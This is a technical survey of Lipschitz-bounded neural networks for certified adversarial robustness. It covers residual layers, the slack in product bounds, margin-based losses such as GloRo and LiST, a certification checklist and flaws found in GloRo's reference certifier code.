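A ReLU network with seven layers falls well short of a GroupSort network with three. On mixtures of Gaussians in 20 dimensions, even a 30-layer ReLU network gave an estimate of only 11.6, while ten-layer networks with any of the other activations reached about 13.2. These results suggest replacing ReLU for certification, but they give little reason to prefer a learned activation to GroupSort.

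### Residual layers in which ReLU is enough

The first theorem assumes a plain chain of layers, and a suitable residual layer avoids its conclusion while keeping ReLU. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²,

which have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The residual layer of Araujo and colleagues, with its rescaled columns, has a similar form.

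One such layer computes MaxMin exactly. Let W be the single row (−1/√2, 1/√2), with τ = 2 and b = 0. The layer then maps (x₁, x₂) to

(x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)),

which is the larger value followed by the smaller. For example, (1, 4) becomes (4, 1). ReLU discards part of its own input here, but the unchanged copy of x still carries that part forward.

Li and colleagues left residual connections out of their networks, arguing that a residual block can preserve gradient length only if it just adds a constant to its input. This is true of a layer that averages x with a branch whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, as in Parseval networks, because the averaged gradient keeps its full length only where the gradients from the two branches agree. Murari and colleagues' layer instead subtracts a branch whose Lipschitz constant can be 2. The layer as a whole still has a Lipschitz constant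 of at most 1 because the same matrix W appears on both sides of the ReLU.

They prove that networks of these layers can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on a bounded region. The first proof starts with a linear map into a larger space and limits only the constant of the whole network, not the norm of that map. The product bound can therefore exceed 1, which is a drawback for certification. The theorem also does not cover existing implementations, which cap the map's norm at 1. A second construction limits every part explicitly and needs only d + 3 units per layer for d inputs, but it places specially constrained linear maps between the residual layers and may need many layers. The proofs show that ReLU is no obstacle in principle, but the paper contains no experiments, so how well such networks train remains an open question.

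### What to log during training

A single number per layer reveals most of the shrinkage caused by the weights. For an n-by-n matrix it is

r = ‖W‖_F / (√n · ‖W‖),

where ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm. This is the root mean square of the singular values relative to the largest. An orthogonal matrix has r = 1 and a large Gaussian one has r = 0.5. For a convolution with c input and c output channels, circular padding and a stride of one, the kernel's Frobenius norm divided by √c · ‖W‖ gives the same quantity, where ‖W‖ is the true norm of the layer. The 3-by-3 kernel with every entry 1/3, whose norm is 3, has r = 1/3.

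Because r describes a random gradient, it is worth comparing with real ones. On a batch of training images, one can record the gradient's length before and after it passes back through each weight matrix and each activation. If r is low but real gradients keep their length through the weights, they lie along well-preserved directions and the small singular values may do no harm. If real gradients shrink there too, the weights are shrinking them more than the cap requires, and starting from orthogonal matrices or changing to orthogonal layers can reduce the loss of length. Layers with more outputs than inputs need some allowance, since they shorten a random gradient even when their columns are orthonormal. With twice as many outputs as inputs, about 71 per cent of the length remains.

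If the gradient shrinks at the activations, the share of images on which each ReLU unit is active helps to explain why. A unit that is active on about half the images blocks the gradient on the rest, while a unit that is active on every image passes the gradient but adds no nonlinearity. MaxMin never shrinks the gradient, but a pair whose two values keep the same order on every image is also linear, so the equivalent figure to log for MaxMin is the share of pairs whose order changes between images.

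For the whole network, the useful quantity is the gradient of the margin with respect to the image. If the product bound is L, this gradient's length is at most √2 · L. Dividing its actual length by √2 · L gives the fraction of the permitted slope that the network uses at that image. Unlike the gradients of the loss, which shrink as the network becomes confident, this fraction does not depend on how well the network already fits its training data or on the scale of its scores.

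## How loose the product bound is, and how to measure it

When gradients shrink as they pass back through the layers, the network amplifies changes less than its product bound allows. If this happens at every input, the product bound exceeds the true Lipschitz constant. The factor between the two is the slack, and a slack of 2 halves every certified radius. One can rarely compute the slack exactly, because finding the true constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, credit this result to Virmaux and Scaman. But one can put an upper limit on the slack and find where it comes from.

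### Layers that stretch different directions

Suppose the first layer is the diagonal matrix diag(1, 0.25) and the second is diag(0.25, 1). Each has a spectral norm of 1, so the product bound is 1. Together they multiply every input by 0.25, so the true constant is 0.25 and the bound is four times too large. Two copies of diag(1, 0.25) have the same singular values and product bound, but their true constant is 1, so the bound is exact.

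The product bound is exact for two linear layers only if the input change that the first layer stretches most comes out along a direction that the second layer also stretches most. If these two directions are 45 degrees apart in the example, the true constant is 0.75 and the slack is 1.34. Slack also compounds with depth. Ten of the opposed pairs in a row still have a product bound of 1, but they shrink every input to about a millionth of its length. In wide layers with random weights, the directions are nearly perpendicular, which is why the chain of ten Gaussian layers in the previous section had a true norm of about 1/190 and therefore a slack of about 190.

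In a ReLU network, rescaling single units can remove some of this slack after training. With a ReLU between the two diagonal layers, one can multiply the second hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 4 and divide its outgoing weights by 4. The network still computes the same function, but its layers are now diag(1, 1) and diag(0.25, 0.25), and the product bound is exactly 0.25. Rescaling works here because each direction involves only one unit, but it cannot realign directions that mix several units.

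Square orthogonal layers avoid the problem because they stretch every direction equally and their product is also orthogonal. Rectangular layers with orthonormal rows or columns also avoid it if the widths only shrink or only grow. The bound can still be loose when a layer that widens is followed by one that narrows. If the first layer maps x to (x, 0) and the second keeps only the second entry, the output is always zero, although both norms are 1. Li and colleagues note that in their convolutional networks usually only the first layer widens.

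### Units that block the change

Activations can make the product bound loose even when every weight matrix is orthogonal. The function ReLU(−ReLU(x)) has weights 1 and −1, which are both orthogonal 1-by-1 matrices. Its product bound is 1, but its output is zero for every x, because the second ReLU never receives a positive input.

The absolute value, computed as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has a true Lipschitz constant of 1 but a product bound of 2. The first layer turns a change in x into equal and opposite changes in two units, which together form a vector √2 times as long as the original change. ReLU then blocks one of them. The last layer also has a norm of √2, but it stretches a change by that much only when both units change by the same amount, and here only one changes.

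MaxMin only reorders its inputs, so in a network of square orthogonal layers with MaxMin between them, the Jacobian is orthogonal at almost every input and the slack is exactly 1.

### Norms that are too high to begin with

The product bound can also be loose because the bounds on individual layers are loose. Bounding the norm of a 3-by-3 convolution by three times the norm of its reshaped kernel can overestimate it by a factor of up to three. Even a factor of 1.5 in each of ten layers makes the product 58 times too large. If training enforces a cap through such a bound, the certificate is loose and, Li and colleagues argue, the network is biased towards convolutions with small norms. They found that many singular values fell to zero when they orthogonalized the reshaped kernel and divided it by the kernel width.

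The constants used for activation functions can also be too large. Luo and colleagues found that Virmaux and Scaman had listed the sigmoid's constant as 1 instead of 1/4, and that Gouk and colleagues had listed 1 instead of 1/2 for softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, using 1 instead of 1/4 makes the bound about a million times too large. Unlike slack from misaligned layers or blocked units, these errors can be removed by using the exact constants, without changing the network.

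### Steep slopes far from the data

A network's Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope over all possible inputs, including ones that never occur in practice. The function x + 10 · ReLU(x − 5) has a slope of 1 up to x = 5 and a slope of 11 beyond it. If x is a pixel value between 0 and 1, the slope is always 1, so even the exact global constant of 11 gives certified radii eleven times too small.

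If an attacker can submit only valid images, a certificate may use the steepest slope within the box of allowed pixel values. This is sound because the box is convex, so the straight line between two valid images stays inside it. But proving a bound on that slope requires knowing which units can become active inside the box, and the product of the layer norms doesn't include that information.

### Measuring the ratio

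The measurement compares the product bound with the steepest slope that one can actually find.

1. Fix the trained network as it will run in use. Compute a proven upper bound on each layer's norm, and multiply these together with the constants of the activations, branches and batch normalization.
2. Compute the norm of the Jacobian J at each image in a large sample. For a network with ten scores, ten backward passes give the ten rows of J, and the largest eigenvalue of the 10-by-10 matrix JJᵀ is the square of the norm.
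3. Search for steeper slopes, starting from the steepest images and from random points.
4. Divide the product bound by the largest slope found.

For smooth networks, Luo and colleagues search by gradient ascent on the length of the network's gradient. This fails for ReLU and MaxMin networks because their Jacobian is constant within each linear piece, so its norm gives the search no direction to follow. One can instead vary two inputs x and x′ to increase

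‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

By definition, the Lipschitz constant is at least the ratio of output distance to input distance for any pair of distinct inputs, so even a poor search gives a valid lower bound. The two inputs should be far enough apart that rounding errors don't dominate the difference.

Suppose the product bound is 12, the steepest slope on the data is 3, and a search for steeper slopes finds one of 4. The true constant then lies between 4 and 12, so the slack, which is the product bound divided by the true constant, is between 1 and 3.

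A successful attack gives another upper limit. If a change of length a alters a prediction with margin M, the true constant L must satisfy M ≤ √2 · L · a. If the product bound P certifies a radius of r = M/(√2 · P) for the same image, it follows that

P/L ≤ a/r.

For the small convolutional network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained in the usual way, the median attack was about eighty times as large as the median certified radius. The bound they used was therefore at most about eighty times too large, assuming both medians cover the same images.

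We can find which steps make the bound loose by following a small input change through the network, in the direction that the Jacobian at one image stretches most. At each weight matrix W, the fraction of the maximum stretch used by a change h is ‖Wh‖ / (‖W‖ · ‖h‖). At each activation, the fraction is the length of the change after the activation divided by its length before. If the bound uses a constant of 1 for each activation, the product of all the fractions equals the Jacobian's norm at that image divided by the product bound. For the absolute value, the fractions are 1 at the first layer, 0.71 at the ReLU step and 0.71 at the last layer, which multiply to 0.5.

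### What the ratio proves

The ratio of the product bound to the steepest slope found by the search is never smaller than the slack. If the ratio is near 1, the product bound is almost exact, and a better bound on the Lipschitz constant could hardly increase the certified radii. A large ratio can mean that the bound is loose or that the search missed the steepest point. Solvers based on semidefinite programming can give tighter upper bounds but need more computation, and Wang and Manchester note that they are practical only for relatively small dense networks. The slope found by the search cannot replace the product bound in a certificate, because the network may be steeper elsewhere.

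Even a ratio of exactly 1 does not make the certified radii exact. For example, a classifier could predict the class from the sign of the score |x| + 1. A MaxMin network can compute this score with a product bound equal to its true Lipschitz constant, and the score's slope has size 1 everywhere except at zero. At x = 3 the score is 4, so the certified radius is 4, but the score is positive for every x, so no change to x can alter the prediction. The certified radius is calculated as if the score kept falling at the maximum rate, while the actual score falls only until x = 0 and then rises.

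This effect may be large in trained networks. On MNIST, Li and colleagues' larger convolutional network with orthogonal layers and MaxMin had a certified accuracy of 56.4 per cent at a radius of 1.58, and an accuracy of 86.4 per cent under a multi-step gradient attack of the same size. The attack may have missed some harmful changes, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two. But slack in the product bound is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because nearly every part of this network preserves gradient length.

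Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, describe the same weakness in networks that assign a class to every pixel. Their certificate converts a limit on the change in the image into a limit on the total change in all the scores, then counts how many pixels an attacker could cause the network to misclassify by applying that total to the least secure pixels first. The result is pessimistic because there may be no change to the image that produces that combination of score changes. Massena and colleagues accept this because their method is fast, computing certificates for a 1,024-by-1,024 street image in less than a tenth of a second.

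### Ratios in trained networks

Wang and Manchester measured the ratio on a task where the search is easy. They trained networks with one input and one output to fit a square wave that jumps between 0 and 1. A steeper network fits the jumps better, so training pushes the slope toward the permitted maximum. The table gives upper limits on the looseness of each certified bound, calculated from their measurements.

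| Layers | Bound of 1 | Bound of 5 | Bound of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 1.30 | 2.21 | 2.09 |
| Orthogonal | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| Residual layers of Araujo and colleagues | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.47 |
| Sandwich layers | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.06 |

The bounds for the AOL and orthogonal networks are products of spectral norms. For the residual networks, the bound is the product of the Lipschitz constants of whole residual layers, each including its activation. Wang and Manchester's own design, the sandwich layer, places the activation between two matrices that are constructed together, and the resulting bound accounts for how neighbouring layers interact.

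At a bound of 1, each AOL and orthogonal layer came within 1 per cent of its own limit, so almost all the slack came from composing the layers. Orthogonal weights could not prevent this, because a network with a single input and a single output has to widen and then narrow.

The search found a slope of 0.999 in the sandwich network with a bound of 1, so the network's true Lipschitz constant is between 0.999 and 1. The product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices was about 65.9, so the product bound was about 66 times too large.

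The Wasserstein distance experiments of Anil and colleagues also give upper bounds on the slack. Apart from sampling error, each estimate is at most the network's Lipschitz constant times the true distance. The true distance for the cones was 1, so the estimate is a lower bound on the constant. With 512 inputs, three layers and a product bound of 1, the slack is therefore at most 2.2 for ReLU, 1.4 for MaxMin and 1.0 for FullSort.

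On MNIST, the ReLU network with orthonormal weights reached a slope of about 8 out of a permitted 10, so its bound is loose by a factor of at most about 1.25. The GroupSort network's bound was almost tight. These estimates use slopes measured only at data points, so searching other inputs for steeper slopes could only lower the estimated looseness.

Li and colleagues' estimates for generated STL-10 images are harder to interpret because nobody knows the true distance. It is at least about 9.91, the estimate from the best network, which used orthogonal convolutions and MaxMin. With MaxMin, orthogonalized reshaped kernels reached 8.95 and one-sided spectral normalization reached 7.39. On average, these two networks therefore used at most about 90 and 75 per cent of the slope they were allowed between real and generated images. These percentages do not measure slack, because a network with a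 low average slope may still be steep somewhere.

Measuring how loose a product bound is requires comparing it with a slope of the network, so a large bound alone, such as the 10²⁷ that Khromov and Singh found for an untrained ResNet50, is not enough. The 66-fold growth of the bound during training does not necessarily mean that it became looser, because the true constant may have grown too.

### Whether training can make the bound tight

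Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) argue in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that bounding a network layer by layer limits what it can certify. Anil and colleagues cite Huster and colleagues' proof that capped ReLU networks cannot approximate even the absolute value when one measures a change by its largest entry, in which case the cap applies to the sum of the absolute weights in each row.

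This holds at any depth because every layer preserves two limits. When the input is a single number x, the slope of every unit has size at most 1, and its slopes at any two values of x differ by at most 1. Both limits hold in the first layer, where the slopes are constant before the activation. ReLU either keeps a slope or replaces it with zero, and both limits survive this because a slope of size at most 1 is at most 1 away from zero. The next layer takes weighted sums in which the absolute weights add up to at most 1, so both limits still hold. The absolute value needs slopes of 1 and −1, which differ by 2 and so exceed the second limit.

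This affects certified radii. Suppose one class occupies the interval from −1 to 1 and the other class lies outside it. The score |x| − 1 would certify each point's full distance to the boundary. A capped ReLU network needs a score that falls at one boundary and rises at the other, and the sizes of the two slopes add up to at most 1. So beyond at least one end of the interval, it can certify at most half the true distance to the boundary, however it is trained.

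In Euclidean length, the limit is less severe. A capped ReLU network with one hidden layer can reach at most |x|/2, but on a bounded range a deeper one can do better with only two units per layer. As x increases, the values of the two units trace a path in the plane. Each layer rotates the plane so that one ReLU bends the path slightly at x = 0, while a large bias keeps the other unit active. If an even number k of layers each bend the path by 180/k degrees, the path finally folds back on itself, and the last layer reads off a multiple of |x|. Each bend shortens one half of the path by the cosine of the angle. Alternating between the halves gives a slope of

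cos(180°/k)^(k/2),

which is 0.78 for ten layers and 0.98 for a hundred. ReLU can thus come close to the full slope, but only with great depth, and training may not find such weights. In Anil and colleagues' experiments on cones, extra depth helped the ReLU networks only slightly.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, reply that a network trained against its own bound, with a loss that includes the bound, can learn weights for which the bound is tight. A global constant is not an obstacle in itself. If every point of class A is at least 2ε from every point of class B, consider the score

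s(x) = ½ · (distance from x to B − distance from x to A).

Moving x changes each distance by at most the length of the move, so s has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. At any point of A, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2ε, so s is at least ε and certifies a radius of ε. The same holds for B with the sign reversed. It is still uncertain whether a network with a small product bound can compute such a score, and whether training finds it.

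The square-wave experiment supports the reply. On the same task, the slack of the product bound was about 66 when nothing in training limited the product, and at most 1.35 with AOL or orthogonal layers, which limit it. This evidence is indirect, because those layers cap the product by construction, not through the loss. It also does not refute Huster and colleagues, whose result is about which functions a capped network can compute. A linear classifier trained in the ordinary way has no slack, and a ReLU network's slack can shrink if more of its units stay active, making it closer to linear.

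A tight bound therefore has to be judged together with accuracy. Of the four designs, Wang and Manchester's sandwich network, whose layers could have norms above 1, came closest to the best possible fit of the square wave at a bound of 10. On CIFAR-100, with 48 million weights each, sandwich layers classified 57.5 per cent of clean images correctly, compared with 52.2 per cent for orthogonal layers and 31.6 per cent for AOL. Under attacks of length 36/255, the figures were 48.5, 42.5 and 26.5 per cent. Limiting the product of the norms may therefore lower accuracy more than bounding the whole network does, although other differences between the designs could also explain the gap.

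## Training for margin and issuing sound certificates

A capped network can have a tight product bound L and still yield almost no useful certificates. The certified radius is the margin divided by √2·L, and the cap limits only L. The margin depends on the training loss, and ordinary cross-entropy does little to widen it beyond a few units.

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss at margin M is log(1 + e^(−M)), and its gradient with respect to M has size 1/(1 + e^M). At a margin of 5, the gradient is only 0.007. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is commonly measured at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. With a Lipschitz bound of L = 128, certifying that radius requires a margin of 25.6, where the gradient is about 8 × 10⁻¹², so the loss does almost nothing to push the margin that high. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained such a network with a bound of 128. It classified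 88.6 per cent of test images correctly, but its certified accuracy was only 0.8 per cent.

### Why the bound matters under a loss of fixed scale

Rescaling the scores of a finished network leaves its certified radii unchanged, but rescaling them during training changes the loss and therefore the trained weights. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, point out that tuning the Lipschitz bound is equivalent to tuning the scale of the scores inside the loss. Dividing the scores of a network with a bound of 1 by a temperature t gives the same loss as a network with a bound of 1/t.

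In a small example of the effect, half the training examples are negative and lie at x = 0, 45 per cent are positive and lie at x = 4, and 5 per cent are positive and lie at x = −1. The classifier predicts the class from the sign of a score f(x), whose slope is at most 1 in magnitude. Minimizing cross-entropy at any temperature requires f(4) = f(0) + 4 and f(−1) = f(0) + 1, so only f(0) remains free.

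| Temperature | Equivalent bound | f(−1) | f(0) | f(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.73 | −1.73 | 2.27 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.38 | −0.62 | 3.38 |

At a temperature of 1, the classifier misclassifies the small group and certifies the examples at zero to a radius of 1.73. At 0.1, it satisfies the same cap and classifies every example correctly, but the radius at zero falls to 0.62.

Béthune and colleagues describe training at the two extremes of temperature. At very high temperatures the loss is almost linear, so training maximizes the average certificate, with misclassified examples counted as negative. This can produce a poor classifier, with an error close to one half even for some pairs of classes that do not overlap. At very low temperatures training approaches the highest possible accuracy on the training data, but needs more data to avoid overfitting. A network with no cap on its Lipschitz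 constant is similar to the low-temperature extreme. Its cross-entropy can approach zero only if the score gap between differently labelled examples grows without limit, and since the distance between those examples is fixed, the Lipschitz constant must do the same.

They blame the default temperature of 1 for part of the low accuracy people associate with capped networks. A cap does not restrict the shape of the decision boundary, and one of their capped networks reached 99.96 per cent training accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels.

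### Losses with a target margin

The hinge loss sets the required margin directly:

max(0, m − M).

The gradient of the hinge loss has constant size until the margin M reaches the target m, and is zero beyond it. The target for a certified radius r is m = √2 · L · r. For two classes with labels y = ±1, Béthune and colleagues also use the loss −yf(x) + α · max(0, m − yf(x)), whose first term rewards larger values of yf(x). With α = 0, minimizing this loss maximizes the average certificate, and as α grows, the loss approaches the hinge loss.

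Lipschitz-margin training, from Tsuzuku and colleagues, builds the target into cross-entropy. It adds √2 · L · r to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss, which becomes

log(1 + Σ e^(s_j + √2·L·r − s_y)),

where s_y is the score of the correct class and the sum covers the others. The loss is small only if the margin comfortably exceeds √2 · L · r, which is the condition for certifying the image at radius r. L is an estimate of the network's bound computed from the current weights, so training can reduce the loss by widening the margin or by lowering L.

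When the layers already have a cap of 1, L is a constant and the added term becomes a fixed offset. Prach and Lampert train their column-rescaled networks with

t · crossentropy(y, softmax((s − u·y)/t)),

where s is the vector of scores and y is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting u from the correct score has the same effect on the softmax as adding u to all the others, so u = √2 corresponds to a target radius of 1. As t approaches zero, the loss approaches the hinge loss with m = u. At their setting of t = 1/4 and with two classes, the gradient has size 0.97 at a margin of 0.5, 0.5 at the target, and 0.02 at one unit above it.

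They also varied u and t together on CIFAR-10, keeping the ratio u/t fixed. Apart from the overall size of the loss, each row of the table is therefore equivalent to using the same loss with a different Lipschitz bound. The last four columns give certified accuracy in per cent at four radii.

| Target radius | Equivalent bound | Clean accuracy | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
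| 1/16 | 64 | 79.8 | 45.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 30.8 |
| 16 | 1/4 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |

At radius 1, certified accuracy ranged from zero to 30.8 per cent depending on the target, with the same architecture and cap. In most columns, the best target was somewhat larger than the radius tested, and at radius 1 it was four times larger. A target of 16 was too high for every radius.

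### GloRo and the abstain score

GloRo, short for globally robust, is the method that Leino and colleagues use to train a network against its own bound. It adds one more output, the abstain score, to the class scores:

s_⊥ = max over j ≠ y of (s_j + ε · L_j).

Here y is the predicted class, ε is the radius to certify, and L_j bounds how fast the lead of y over class j can change. The abstain score is the highest score that any other class could reach, relative to y, within distance ε. If s_y is higher, the prediction is certified at radius ε. Otherwise the network abstains. The simplest version sets L_j to the sum of separate bounds for the two scores. The tighter version bounds their difference by multiplying the product of the earlier layers' norms by the length of the difference between the last layer's rows for y and j.

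Suppose the scores are 4, 2.5 and 2.2, and ε is 0.4. The hidden layers have norms of 4 and 0.5, with a product of 2. The rows of the last layer have length one, and the row for class 1 is perpendicular to the row for class 2 and opposite to the row for class 3. The row for class 1 therefore differs from the other two by vectors of length √2 and 2, which gives L₂ = 2.83 and L₃ = 4. Class 2 could reach 2.5 + 0.4 × 2.83 = 3.63, and class 3 could reach 2.2 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.8. The abstain score is 3.8, which is below 4, so the network predicts class 1 with a certificate. Class 3 limits the radius to 0.45, even though class 2 has a higher score. The simpler bound uses 2 + 2 = 4 for both of the other classes, so the abstain score would be 4.1 and the network would abstain.

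Training treats the abstain output as a class that is never correct and applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the outputs. In the example, the loss is 0.33 without the abstain score and 0.79 with it. Reducing the norm of either hidden layer by 10 per cent would lower the loss to 0.74 if the class scores stayed the same. GloRo therefore penalizes the product of the layer norms without capping any single layer, so one layer can have a norm of 4 if another's is small enough to offset it.

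The network can also learn the scale of its scores. Multiplying the last layer by ten multiplies all four scores by ten, which reduces the loss in the example to 0.13 because the prediction is certified. The same change would increase the loss for an image on which the network abstains. Once the network certifies an image at ε, either larger scores or a wider radius can reduce the loss, so ε largely determines the radii the network is trained to reach.

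Leino and colleagues obtained better certified accuracy with a loss that has separate terms for correctness and robustness. It is the ordinary cross-entropy plus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities with and without the abstain output. With the arguments in the order they print, this divergence is infinite, because the network without the abstain output gives abstention a probability of zero. With the arguments swapped, it equals −log(1 − p_⊥), where p_⊥ is the probability of abstaining. Setting λ = 1 then gives exactly the simpler GloRo loss, and a larger λ puts more weight on avoiding abstention.

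Training against the bound also made the bound tighter. The CIFAR-10 network had a global bound of 15.8, and the steepest slope a search found was 11.0, so the bound was at most about 1.4 times the true maximum slope. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the bound was 12.5 and the steepest slope found was 5.9, a ratio of 2.1. A standard CIFAR-10 network had a bound on the order of 10⁷.

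### Choosing the bound by calibration

Chiron and colleagues use calibration to choose the Lipschitz bound. A calibrated classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, so 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for a trained network, divides the scores by the number T that minimizes cross-entropy on held-out images. T is above 1 if the network is overconfident and below 1 if it is underconfident.

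Their method, Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST), uses T to adjust the bound while training continues. After each pass through the data, it sets

new L = L / T.

For example, if L is 40 and T is 1.25, the next bound is 32. The bound stops changing when T reaches 1. LiST then fixes L and trains for 100 more passes, including the held-out tenth of the data.

In a CIFAR-10 experiment with fixed bounds, the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was lowest near L = 32. Multiplying the scores of a trained network with L = 1 by only 1.85 was enough to calibrate it. The two numbers differ because training with a larger bound produces a different and more accurate network. LiST converged to L ≈ 34.7 on the same dataset, and runs with starting values from 0.01 to 10 ended within 3 per cent of one another. The table shows percentages, with certified accuracy at a radius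 of 36/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Calibration error | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1 | 23.0 | 55.9 |
| L = 4 | 78.2 | 13.5 | 62.1 |
| L = 16 | 85.5 | 3.2 | 47.2 |
| L = 32 | 86.7 | 1.6 | 30.8 |
| L = 128 | 88.6 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| LiST, no offset | 86.6 | 0.8 | 34.5 |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9 | 1.2 | 63.1 |

The certified accuracy of LiST without an offset is uncertain. The main comparison gives 34.5 per cent, averaged over three runs, but another table in the same paper gives 25.8 per cent for the same dataset and bound. The lower figure fits better with the fixed-bound results, in which certified accuracy falls steadily as L rises above 4.

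The calibrated bound is a poor choice for certification, since a fixed bound of L = 4 certifies about twice as many images. Chiron and colleagues acknowledge that calibration does not necessarily maximize certified robustness. An offset of 3 in the loss raises certified accuracy to 63.1 per cent, about one percentage point above the network with L = 4, and keeps the calibration error low. LiST is therefore useful when the confidence scores matter as well as the certificates, but the offset still needs tuning. Without an offset, LiST reached a certified accuracy of 10.4 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 12.9 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet.

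### A checklist for certification

Training can use an approximate bound. Leino and colleagues accept a rough power iteration estimate at each step because they recompute the bound afterwards for the final certificate, which has stricter requirements.

1. **Fix the function.** Certify the weights and settings that the deployed network will use, after any compression or rounding of the weights.
2. **Bound every norm from above.** Leino and colleagues recommend running power iteration to convergence, but a proven upper bound, such as the one from Gram iteration, is safer.
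3. **Include every operation.** The product must cover activations, normalization, branches and pooling as well as the weights. Max pooling over 3-by-3 windows that move two pixels at a time can double the length of a change, because one pixel can be the maximum in four windows.
4. **Include the input scaling.** Many programs subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation. The subtraction has no effect on the bound, but dividing by 0.25 multiplies every change by 4. A radius of 0.4 measured after this step is only 0.1 in the original pixel values. If the channels have different deviations, the smallest one determines the factor.
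5. **Check every rival class.** The lead over each rival must be strictly larger than the change that the bound allows. A tie for first place has a radius of zero.
6. **Round in the safe direction.** Round the bounds up and the margins down. If rounding can shift each computed score by at most e, subtract 4e from the margin, 2e for the original input and 2e for the changed one.
7. **Attack the certified images.** One adversarial example inside a certified radius proves that the certificate is wrong. Finding none does not prove that it is right.

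### Errors in GloRo's reference code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the code that accompanies GloRo. All three can produce false certificates, although the theorem behind GloRo is correct.

One flaw is in the power iteration, where the code rescales the vector in each round and adds 10⁻⁹ to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. For a layer with a norm of σ, the correct divisor is close to σ², so the added constant matters when σ is around 3 × 10⁻⁵ or less. The vector then shrinks from round to round, and the code underestimates the norm. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, it returned a norm about 6 per cent too low.

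To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier without robustness training, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This leaves the network's predictions and true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged, but makes one layer's weights small enough to trigger the error. The code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 per cent at a radius of 1.58. Attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images.

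The code also mishandles ties. When computing the abstain score, it should leave out only the predicted class, but it leaves out every class tied for the highest score. With scores of 2, 2 and 1, it therefore ignores the second class, although the slightest change could make that class win. If all the scores are equal, the code certifies the prediction at any radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs by gradient descent, and Tobler and colleagues found some for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

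The remaining flaw comes from floating-point arithmetic. With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, near the smallest that 32-bit floats represent at full precision, the code computes a Lipschitz bound of zero and certifies every input at every radius.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check mathematical proofs about the code. The replacement computes norms by Gram iteration with exact fractions. To stop the fractions from growing too long, it cuts them to 16 decimal places in each round and adds a bound on the resulting error. To compute √x, it starts from a number r above √x and repeatedly replaces r with the average of r and x/r. This average is never below √x, so stopping early still gives an upper bound.

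The table compares this certifier with GloRo's code on networks that had GloRo training and no deliberate rescaling.

| Data | Radius | Certified accuracy, verified code | Difference from GloRo's code | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | −0.01 points | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | −0.03 points | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | −0.22 points | 19 hours |

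On these networks, the sound bounds reduce certified accuracy very little. Computing them takes a long time but is needed only once per network, and certifying each output then takes about 8 milliseconds. The small differences in accuracy suggest that the flaws had little effect on ordinary GloRo results. The flaws matter most when someone else supplies the weights or chooses the inputs.

The verified certifier handles only dense ReLU networks without biases. Its proof assumes a few standard facts about norms and treats the network as computing with exact real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors in its scores could invalidate a certificate that holds only narrowly.

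## Certified accuracy compared with orthogonal layers

Any layer with a proven bound on its norm can support a sound certificate, so the choice between capped and orthogonal layers depends on how many images can be certified with each and how much computation each needs. In principle, layers with a cap of 1 cannot do worse than orthogonal layers, because every orthogonal matrix satisfies the cap. The experiments test which weights training finds under each constraint. Many of the experiments also differ in architecture, loss and training time, which can change certified accuracy more than the choice of layer does.

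### Building an orthogonal convolution

The Björck iteration makes a dense layer orthogonal. Convolutions need other methods, because orthogonalizing the reshaped kernel does not make the layer itself orthogonal.

Li and colleagues' block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP) builds an orthogonal convolution from small kernels. Let P be a symmetric projection matrix, which keeps the part of a vector lying in some subspace and removes the rest. A kernel two pixels wide with weights P and I − P leaves one part of the signal in place and moves the other by one pixel. With circular padding, the move does not change the length of that part, and the two parts remain perpendicular, so the kernel preserves the signal's length. BCOP combines horizontal and vertical kernels of this kind with one orthogonal matrix across the channels, using 2k − 1 trained matrices for a k-by-k kernel. It can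 produce only some orthogonal convolutions.

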